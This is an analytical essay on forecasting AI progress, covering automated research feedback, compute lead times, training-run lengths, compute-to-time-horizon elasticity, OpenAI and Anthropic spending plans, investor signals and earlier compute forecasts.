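Naam nevertheless expects very rapid progress. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. He also wrote in September, before METR's report, that there were no signs of acceleration. That claim is now hard to defend for Anthropic, though his estimate of the feedback may still be right.

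The model leaves out the feedback from revenue, in which more capable AI earns more money to pay for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues set this aside partly because it works more slowly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes it. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors are enough for growth to become explosive within six years. Full automation is a strong assumption, given that AI at Anthropic still works mainly as an assistant.

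Shortages of other inputs would weaken the feedback. If AI can design experiments faster than a developer can run them, adding more AI labour soon stops helping. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace research compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive.

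#### Growth spurts

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model whose training needs two processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each process uses half of the compute and AI makes one ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement in the same process cuts the total only to 50.5, raising overall efficiency by 9%. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt and think AI is likely to cause some, because it does best on problems where results are easy to check.

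METR saw no evidence that Anthropic would face major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in that conclusion, because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

To recognise a spurt from outside, an analyst would need to know how much AI labour developers use and which parts of training it improves. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much developers spend on inference for research, and they ask developers to publish it. A steep, continuing rise in that spending while efficiency gains shrank would suggest that returns to ideas were falling, even if total spending still seemed to be producing as much progress as before.

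## Planned computing power as an advance signal

Developers sign contracts for chips, power and buildings long before a model runs on them. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that securing computing power takes commitments years in advance, according to The American Bazaar. If planned compute grows more slowly, capability growth may slow too, and an analyst could see this risk well before benchmark scores changed. For this, the analyst needs to know how long planned compute takes to arrive and how much capability it brings.

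### Lead times at each scale

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, by working out what a developer has to wait for at each level of investment.

| Investment in compute | What the developer waits for | Lead time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none | Google Cloud accepts some bookings a few hours ahead |
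| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About 6 months | Meta took 6 months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years | Sites for hundreds of thousands of chips |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years | A 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, planned to take 2 years |
| $30 billion | More machines in existing chip factories | About 2 years | The machines alone take 12–18 months to arrive |
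| $300 billion | New chip factories | 4–5 years | TSMC's Arizona factory, about 3 years for construction alone |

Longer waits slow growth if investors want to see results from one project before they pay for the next, as Edelman and Ho expect. Otherwise, a developer that started a bigger project every year would still finish one every year, however long each took.

Edelman and Ho's forecast for a trillion-dollar cluster depends heavily on how much each tenfold increase in compute lengthens projects and on whether the delays accumulate. In 2025 OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, and a trillion-dollar cluster would be about 67 times as large, or 1.8 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase added a year and projects overlapped, the cluster would be delayed by about two years. Edelman and Ho get five years, from around 2030 to around 2035, because they let the delays accumulate.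 The delay is roughly that long if every round of growth waits for the previous one and a round that takes one year today takes two once OpenAI has ten times the compute. They also consider it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months, in which case the same calculation gives a delay of about a year and a half.

The best-known counterexample is Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips that xAI built in 122 days. Projects of that size usually take one to two years. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and open the first buildings of a large site while they construct the rest. But Colossus shows only that a company can build much faster than usual at that scale. Meta expects its larger Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four or five years.

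OpenAI has not slowed down so far. According to Epoch AI, it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That is faster growth than the 2.2-fold a year that Edelman and Ho started from. OpenAI also does not seem to be waiting for the results of each round. In January 2025 it set a target of securing 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029, and its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that it passed the target in little more than a year. However, not all secured capacity is running yet, and OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in use at the end of 2025.

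Local opposition could add delays that Edelman and Ho did not include. It disrupted at least 45 American data centre projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*. After opponents of data centres did well in the November elections, an OpenAI executive said some of its projects might be late. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*, Friar said the expansion would go ahead.

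#### Limits on funding and market share

*Slowdown After 2028* bases its forecast on spending instead of waiting times. The computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, mostly because developers spent more. If the cost of a leading system kept rising as it did in those years, it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. According to the post, $770 billion is out of reach unless AI has become a huge commercial success by then. Once spending stops growing, computing power grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, or about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth expected between 2022 and 2028 would take until about 2050.

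One commenter thinks this exaggerates the slowdown, because chip production would continue to expand and chipmakers' profit margins would shrink. The commenter estimates 1.56-fold growth a year, still far below the recent rate.

Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their share of the world's AI compute quickly for a few years, after which further scaling would require an economic transformation. If OpenAI's compute kept quadrupling every year while the world's grew 2.5-fold a year, its share would rise from about an eighth to a half in three years.

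### When training runs stop getting longer

Growth in training compute can slow even if a developer's stock of chips keeps growing at the same rate, because part of the growth has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI analysed 38 frontier language models and found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to 3.6-fold if runs stopped getting longer.

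A long run ties a developer to the chips and methods it had at the start. Suppose it must release a model on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more time to train, but with older technology. If chips and methods together improve at a logarithmic rate *g* per year, the effective compute of a run lasting *T* years is proportional to

$$T\,e^{-gT}$$

This is highest when *T* equals 1/*g*. By Epoch's median estimates, each year better methods cut the compute needed to a third and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. That makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length 0.71 years, which matches Epoch's estimate of 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). If runs kept lengthening at the recent rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027, but the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

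Developers could respond by using more chips at once, or by spreading a run across several sites. If they didn't, spending data would not reveal the slowdown, since chips cost the same whether they are used for one long run or two short ones. Faster progress in methods would also lower the limit. If methods improved ninefold a year, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the best run length would be under five months.

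### From research compute to time horizon

To estimate what slower compute growth would do to capability, an analyst needs a formula linking the two. Whitfill and colleagues derive one in three steps. They first assume that the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

Here *C* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and *F* can be any smooth function. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of *A* and *C*. Multiplying that sum by the elasticity *ε* gives their basic equation, *g*<sub>Y</sub> = *ε*(*g*<sub>C</sub> + *g*<sub>A</sub>).

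The second step explains where better algorithms come from. In a standard economic model of ideas, adapted to AI, experiments produce them:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*E* is the compute used for experiments and *k* is a constant. A larger *λ* means that extra experiments help more, and a larger *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

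$$g_A = k\,\frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If experimental compute grows steadily, so does *A* in the end. When *A* grows too slowly, the top of the fraction rises faster than the bottom and progress speeds up. When *A* grows too fast, progress slows down. The two balance when *βg*<sub>A</sub> equals *λg*<sub>E</sub>, so

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

At recent growth rates, half of the adjustment to this balance takes only months.

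The third step assumes that final training runs and experiments take fixed shares of research compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, *g*<sub>R</sub>, and the equation becomes

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_R$$

With a constant *ε*, horizon growth is therefore proportional to the growth of research compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *ε* at about 0.454, and an earlier study of OpenAI put *λ*/*β* at about 0.95. The whole multiplier is then 0.89, so 10% more research compute eventually makes the horizon about 9% longer. Consistent with this, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

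One weakness of the formula is that it assumes final runs and experiments take fixed shares of compute. Whitfill and colleagues show that changes in these shares would cause little error if final runs and experiments used similar amounts of compute. However, final runs take only about a tenth to a quarter of research budgets at the three developers Epoch AI examined. If final runs take a tenth, and their compute grows fivefold a year while compute for experiments grows threefold, the horizon would grow about 18% faster than the formula predicts.

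#### Evidence that the elasticity is constant

Whitfill and colleagues infer that *ε* is constant because the time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. By itself this is weak evidence, because anything else that grew steadily, such as the number of researchers, would fit equally well.

Their comparison of models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families is a better test because training methods stayed the same within each family. It has 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. For Llama, they ran the models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. For Qwen, they inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. They fitted a single slope to all the data, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark.

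That slope explained most of the remaining variation, and it explained even more when each model's compute was replaced with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. At the resulting elasticity of 0.454, using ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon through compute alone takes 4.6 times as much training compute.

A curve whose elasticity falls as compute grows fits even better, with an R² of 0.972 instead of 0.949. An extra parameter usually improves the fit somewhat, but the improvement may also mean that returns weaken at larger scales. If they do, a slowdown in compute would delay AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years relative to the old trend, instead of two.

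### The forecast and later data

Whitfill and colleagues forecast that slower growth in computing power would delay AI's ability to complete month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. They used the spending plans that OpenAI had made by September 2025, which ran to 2030, and assumed that spending would then keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate and that computing power per dollar would keep improving as before. The four-year delay is for a 50% success rate; at 80%, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth in computing power slows.

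Measured horizons have since grown faster than even the old trend. The AI Futures Project estimates that their doubling time has dropped from seven months to 4 or 4.5. If horizons doubled every four months from METR's figure of 16 hours in March 2026, models would reach month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) in spring 2027.

The new doubling times imply that the horizon is growing 56% to 75% faster than under the old trend. If horizon growth is proportional to research-compute growth, research compute would have to grow roughly six- to eightfold a year to explain this, up from between three- and fourfold.

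Most of the available data are inconsistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute rose 4.5-fold, from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Over the same period, the share going to research fell from about three-quarters to about half, so research compute grew only about threefold. Even the top of Epoch's range for 2025 implies less than fourfold growth in research compute. Growth in worldwide chip sales has also slowed since 2023.

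Anthropic comes closer. Its research spending grew at least 4.9-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's acceleration, though more compute for experiments could still have contributed.

The proportional relationship therefore failed its first real test, probably because reasoning models changed how much capability developers could get from the same compute. A compute slowdown could still slow horizon growth. If compute still contributes as much growth as it did under the seven-month trend, and better methods contribute the rest of today's faster growth, halving the growth of compute would cut horizon growth by a little under 30%, rather than the 50% that the proportional relationship predicts. That relationship is more useful as a rough upper estimate of the effect of a compute slowdown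 than as a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon.

### OpenAI's plans in 2026

OpenAI raised its spending plans several times after Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. In February 2026 it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Quartz (2026) reported that the figure had risen to about $750 billion by July, mainly because of new deals with cloud companies. In September, CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) put it at $856 billion.

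The last increase may partly reflect a change in definition. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the highest figure covers "computing power and infrastructure", while February's covered only compute. The $856 billion figure also comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July, the same month as the report of $750 billion.

Each total implies a rough growth rate if it covers 2026 to 2030, OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, and its spending grows by the same percentage every year afterwards. A further assumption is that each dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power every year as it did the year before. The last column applies the proportional model, starting from a four-month doubling time and the roughly fourfold yearly growth in OpenAI's compute during 2024 and 2025.

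| Plan | Yearly growth in spending after 2026 | Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 45% | 2.0-fold | 8.4 months |
| $750 billion | 57% | 2.1-fold | 7.5 months |
| $856 billion | 65% | 2.2-fold | 7.1 months |

All three plans imply much slower growth than in 2026, when OpenAI's spending roughly tripled. For spending to keep tripling each year until 2030, the total would have to be about $6 trillion, seven times the total in the largest plan. The forecast that growth in inputs will slow is therefore much less sensitive to revisions in the plans than the exact growth rate is.

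If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and the slowdown began in January 2027, the $856 billion plan would delay month-long tasks by only about three months. Year-long tasks, at about 2,000 working hours, would arrive in late 2029 instead of mid-2028, or in spring 2030 under the $600 billion plan. These dates call for caution even if the model is right. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration, so an AI with a one-year horizon might not be able to do a year of someone's job.

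The split between research and customers matters about as much as the size of the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports a forecast from early 2026 that training and running OpenAI's models would cost $665 billion by 2030, with nearly $440 billion of that for training. If research took half of the $50 billion in 2026, research spending would have to grow about 66% a year to total $440 billion by 2030, compared with 50% for the whole budget.

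The price of computing power matters even more. If computing power per dollar stopped improving, compute would grow by only 65% a year under the $856 billion plan, and the model's doubling time would rise from 7.1 to about 11 months.

Cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income, is a poor guide to OpenAI's compute plans, though headlines often focus on it. Stan notes that OpenAI's expected burn for 2026–2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even though its compute plans were growing, because partners finance much of the construction. The timing of the burn can also shift a lot. Early in the year OpenAI forecast burning $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. By December, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), it expected $45 billion and $40 billion, which hardly changed the two-year total.

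The plans also have to be physically possible. With 65% annual growth, OpenAI would spend about $366 billion in 2030. Edelman and Ho think that spending this much would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build, so companies would have to start building them by 2026. If too few factories are under construction, compute will probably grow more slowly than OpenAI plans.

### AI systems as a substitute for compute

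The proportional model leaves out research labour. If AI systems can do research, a developer might keep improving its methods even when compute grows slowly, and a warning based on compute plans would then be false.

Whitfill and colleagues make some allowance for labour, but only human labour. They combine experimental compute with staff *L*, so that algorithmic progress becomes

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\left[(1-\alpha)\,g_E + \alpha\,g_L\right]$$

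They take *α*, the weight on labour, to be about 0.67 and assume that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Under these assumptions, halving compute growth slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If a developer also hired more slowly, the slowdown would be closer to 50%.

AI labour could grow much faster than staff. If yearly growth in research compute falls from fourfold to twofold while staff grows 1.6-fold a year, the formula gives a 43% fall in horizon growth. If AI made effective research labour grow threefold a year instead, the fall would be only 24%. Effective research labour would have to grow 6.7-fold every year to offset the slowdown completely.

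Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month. This spending doesn't measure how much work the agents replace, and the gains that technical workers reported to METR were far smaller than the growth in spending.

This formula also lets labour replace compute without limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a formula in which research needs both, so that progress reaches a ceiling if compute stays fixed:

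$$\text{pace} = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

*K* is compute, *L* is research labour, and a negative *ρ* means that neither can fully replace the other. If *K* and *L* both start at 1 and *ρ* is −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing, unlimited labour could make research only about six times as fast. If *ρ* is −0.2, the limit is 32 times.

Forethought argues that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. The AIs doing the research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous, and better algorithms would let each experiment use less compute. Forethought also notes that developers can run fewer experiments at close to the largest scale than they could a decade ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's compute, but that this did not slow algorithmic progress. It tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective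 training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without any new hardware.

A warning based on planned compute could prove wrong long before anything so dramatic happened. Even with a *ρ* of −0.4, five times as much research labour would double the pace of algorithmic progress at constant compute. That could offset much of a compute slowdown, at least until ideas became harder to find. Slower growth in planned compute is therefore good evidence that compute growth will slow, but weaker evidence that capability growth will.

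### A warning about inputs, not returns

Compute plans can't show whether returns are falling. The forecasts above multiply planned growth by an elasticity that researchers measured on older models. If the true elasticity fell by a quarter, the horizon would grow a quarter more slowly even if OpenAI bought every chip it planned to. OpenAI might also plan to buy more compute to make up for the weaker returns, which would raise the forecast just as progress slowed.

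For a slowdown in inputs, however, plans could give several years of warning. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress will be obviously slower only by 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use much larger training systems, and they can keep finding better methods with the compute they already have. On that timeline, an analyst who took OpenAI's 2026 plans seriously would have about five years' notice, whereas a halving of growth would show up in the ECI only six months after it began.

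Such distant plans are easy to revise, so they need to be checked against construction. Epoch AI describes large data centres under construction as early, concrete signals of how fast capacity is growing and where it might reach limits. Sites that take one to two years to build can be used to check a plan only that far ahead. If OpenAI still planned 65% growth for 2028 but the sites under construction in 2027 could support only 30%, the construction figures would be the better forecast.

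## Revenue, share prices and cuts in spending

OpenAI and Anthropic can carry out their compute plans only if customers, lenders and shareholders keep supplying the money. Investors' behaviour might therefore also give warning of a slowdown. But a fall in share prices could mean that investors foresee a slowdown in capability, are reacting to one that has already begun, or are causing one by refusing to pay for more chips.

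### The financing loop

Developers spend revenue and investors' money on compute, which they use to build better models that bring in more revenue. They need most of the money before they earn the revenue it depends on. Bloomberg Opinion (2026) puts the expected spending of OpenAI and Anthropic on data centres, chips and computing power at $1.3 trillion through 2030. OpenAI aims to triple its revenue to more than $100 billion in 2027, according to a report in The Information cited in dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026).

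The loop is slow because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before using it, so a disappointing quarter today might not reduce its compute until a year or more later. Long contracts delay the effect further. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, and more than either outside estimate made before Anthropic disclosed the total. If revenue fell short, Anthropic would still have to pay for this capacity, so the first results would be losses and borrowing.

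Some compute could disappear much faster. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links Anthropic's third-quarter loss to $5 billion of short-term capacity. If Anthropic spent all of that money in the third quarter, it was about half of the company's compute bill.

### Financial and technical returns

Technical returns are the capability gained from each proportional increase in compute, and financial returns are the profit that the spending earns. The two can move in opposite directions. In this invented case, a developer doubles its research compute in year 2 and sells three times as many tokens. The last two columns differ only in the price the developer can charge for those tokens.

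| | Year 1 | Year 2, prices hold | Year 2, prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold (trillion) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $20 | $20 | $10 |
| Revenue | $20 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $5 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Research compute | $10 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Profit or loss | $5 billion | $25 billion | −$5 billion |
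| Capability gained during the year | – | 15 points | 15 points |

The price war turns a $25 billion profit into a $5 billion loss, but the developer still gains 15 points from doubling its research compute. If lenders cover the loss, it can double its research compute again and gain another 15 points in year 3. If they refuse, and it can raise research spending only to $25 billion, it gains about five points. Each doubling of compute would still add 15 points, so the smaller gain would reflect a slowdown of inputs that began with a fall in financial returns.

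Telecoms companies went through something similar. They spent roughly $500 billion on networks in the late 1990s, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026), and by 2001 less than 10% of the fibre laid in America was in use. WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of others collapsed, although the fibre worked and eventually filled with internet traffic.

### Anthropic's third quarter

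Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Quarterly growth therefore fell from 144% to 47%, and the increase in dollars fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Even so, growth of 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year. Much of the commentary on the company's slowing growth uses a third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion, which Anthropic had given prospective investors in October.

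Most of the reported causes are commercial. Anthropic and OpenAI have cut prices to compete for customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. In a survey of 200 companies cited by Bloomberg Opinion, cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, account for more than a third of the tokens that businesses use, up from 23% a year ago. Microsoft and Meta, both large customers, have cut back their internal use of Claude in favour of their own systems.

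Anthropic also chose to give up some revenue by cutting back sales for distillation, in which other developers train their systems on its models' outputs. These sales had made up 5–7% of revenue. Even if the share was 7% and Anthropic lost all of it, that would explain only about a tenth of the fall in the growth rate.

The filed totals imply that Anthropic earned about $1.73 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter, down from $1.82 in the first half of the year. Higher prices for computing power, lower prices for tokens or a larger share of compute for research could each have caused the decline, so it does not show that models were improving less for each unit of compute. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is evidence against this.

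The company's profit figures are even harder to interpret. Anthropic told investors that its adjusted operating margin was 11%, or roughly $1.8 billion of profit. Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* noted that the company had not explained how it calculated the figure. The accounts it then filed showed an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a $974 million profit in the second quarter. Yet over the same two quarters its net loss shrank from $66.3 billion to $23.3 billion. Most of the net loss for the year so far came from changes in the value of convertible notes and related liabilities. Investors can exchange these notes for shares, so the notes become a bigger liability when the company is worth more. A large net loss can therefore be a sign of investors' confidence.

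### The fall in AI shares

Nvidia's shares closed at a record $239.24 on 6 October 2026. In the month to 23 October, an index of American-listed chip companies fell 14% and CoreWeave's shares fell more than 38%, according to The Business Times. EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026) reports that the index dropped 6.7% on 22 October alone. By 20 November Nvidia had lost 48% of its value, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Stock Plunge Wipes Out Nearly $500 Billion in One Day* (2026).

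Doubts about AI spending only partly explain the falls in share prices, and none of the other reported causes was a disappointing model. Asianet Newsable's *SOXX Heads For 7th Straight Losing Session* also lists high inflation, the prospect of higher interest rates, and competition from Chinese memory makers. In November investors worried about a leadership crisis at Nvidia, the midterm elections, and circular financing, in which suppliers invest in the customers who buy from them. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November after Reuters reported that regulators were examining its accounting.

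Business results from the same months give little sign of a slump. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). About $203 billion of the total falls in the financial year that covers most of 2027. These commitments are better evidence about future compute than Nvidia's share price is. However, most of the increase comes from long-term memory contracts, and part of it may reflect higher memory prices.

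Investors reacted more to cash and revenue than to how much computing power companies were buying. In April, Alphabet and Meta each added $10 billion to their spending plans. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares rose 6.6% while Meta's fell more than 6%, and notes that Google sells cloud computing and Meta does not. After its third-quarter results, Alphabet's shares fell about 11% even though its cloud revenue had risen 103%. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that profits had missed forecasts and that the company had spent $9.1 billion more cash than it brought in.

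Microsoft's capital spending came to $45.2 billion in the quarter, 11% less than analysts expected, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Late deliveries probably explain the shortfall better than weak demand, since revenue from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48%.

Capability results showed no sign of a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra was slightly above the ECI trend in September, and OpenAI reported further gains for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Investors might still have foreseen a slowdown that these results were too early to show. If growth had halved at the start of October, the ECI would probably not show it until about April 2027.

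Share prices swung too much to give a useful warning in the meantime. *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that by 1 December Nvidia was about 34% below its record and had regained about a quarter of its value in less than two weeks.

### Meta in 2022 and DeepSeek in 2025

Meta's shares fell by about a quarter on 27 October 2022, after the company forecast capex of $34–39 billion for 2023. In February 2023 it lowered the forecast to $30–33 billion and its shares jumped. It spent about $28 billion that year, 12% less than in 2022. Investors probably influenced this cut, but Meta also said it was redesigning its data centres to handle AI work.

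Frontier capability did not slow noticeably. OpenAI released GPT-4 six weeks after Meta lowered its forecast. The only change of pace Epoch AI identified in these years was an acceleration in 2024, although its test fits a single rate to the whole period before that and could miss a brief dip. Growth in compute did not slow either. Hyperscalers' total capex fell slightly in 2023, but sales of AI chips surged, so companies were spending more on AI chips and less on other things. Meta itself later trained Llama 3.1.

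The second fall followed a technical advance. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed close to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had reported a very low cost for training the model R1 was based on. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if they could train good models so cheaply. That would be a rise in technical returns, so the fall was not a sign that returns were weakening.

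The frontier ECI rose 12.4 points in 2025, close to its usual pace since reasoning models arrived. The four largest hyperscalers increased their capex by about two-thirds that year and did not need fewer chips.

### How investors could slow compute

Both episodes were false alarms, but they are weak evidence on whether a market fall could cause a slowdown today, because hyperscalers paid for most of their data centres with their own cash at the time and now borrow much more. They issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times. In the third quarter, Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, warned in October that access to capital could limit AI expansion more than shortages of chips or memory.

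A lower share price alone does limited damage to a developer's ability to pay for compute. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. To raise $60 billion, the company would have to sell about 4% of its shares at the lower valuation instead of 3%. That difference is too small to stop a developer from buying the same compute.

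Lenders could have a larger effect, because they can refuse to lend at any interest rate a borrower can afford. Credit markets also showed signs of investor concern before chip shares fell in October. Weekly trading in insurance against default by seven AI-linked companies averaged $2 billion in July and exceeded $9 billion in September. However, trading volumes show only that more investors wanted to buy or sell this insurance. Its price and the interest rates on new bonds would be better guides to whether companies can still borrow.

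Even if lenders refused to lend, compute might keep growing, though more slowly. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers' capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and leave them about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If they cut capex by the whole shortfall, they would still spend about $1 trillion. That is about a third more than the four largest plan to spend in 2026, though Bank of America may be counting more companies. A refusal to lend would affect developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI more, because they have no older business whose profits could pay for their compute.

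## Past warnings and what happened next

The share-price falls of 2022 and 2025 were false alarms, but investors were not reacting only to returns to computing power. Warnings published by people who had compared compute, or its cost, with results are a better test, and enough time has passed to check most of them. Some predicted slower growth in compute and others slower growth in capability, so a warning can be right about one and wrong about the other.

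### Forecasts that cost would end compute growth

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of the largest training runs since 2012. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes the main result, that the compute in these runs had doubled every 3.5 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every 18 months would have produced only 12-fold growth.

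Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long anyone could afford this growth. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold every four to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The largest run so far, for DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. At that rate, the cost would reach $20 billion, about what Amazon and Google each had for all their research and development in a year, within 3.7 to 4.6 years. A government willing to spend 1% of American GDP could continue for five or six years, and much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four more. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, until some point between early 2022 and mid-2028.

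The trend ended well before the dates Carey had given as upper limits. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a post from 2021, compute for the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. The post puts the cost of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $5–12 million, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. Developers were therefore far below the spending limit Carey had calculated. Even in 2026 the largest runs cost about $500 million, a fortieth of what he thought a private company could spend. Carey had said the trend might stop early, so his forecast was right, but his reasoning about cost is still untested.

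Compute then started growing again, but more slowly. The American think tank CNAS reported in 2024 that compute for the largest models was doubling about every seven months and that its cost was doubling about every ten months. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that training costs grew about threefold a year between 2009 and mid-2022. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost $20 billion around 2029.

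#### An early argument from falling returns

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post revised in February 2019, Garfinkel used OpenAI's data to argue that progress in capability would slow as well, although many people had taken the data as a sign that powerful AI was close. He pointed out that if compute had grown faster than anyone realised, each unit of it must have contributed less to progress than anyone realised, and that such fast growth was also harder to sustain. He thought that without some major change, progress should slow fairly soon, and that the results by then would be disappointing.

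This is an early version of the argument that falling returns give advance warning. Growth in compute collapsed almost at once, as predicted, but capabilities kept improving. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but it could write passable code and news articles that people mistook for human work. Developers had switched to language and to a new model design, the transformer. Garfinkel had made an exception for major changes, so he was not strictly wrong, but anyone who had planned for a slowdown would have been mistaken.

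#### The CSET forecast of 2022

In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the trend line from OpenAI's publication of the same title. They estimated the cost using the prices Google charged for its chips, then compared it with the cost of some famously expensive projects.

| Date | Cost of the largest training run if the trend continued |
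|---|---|
| End of 2021 | More than $450 million |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory |
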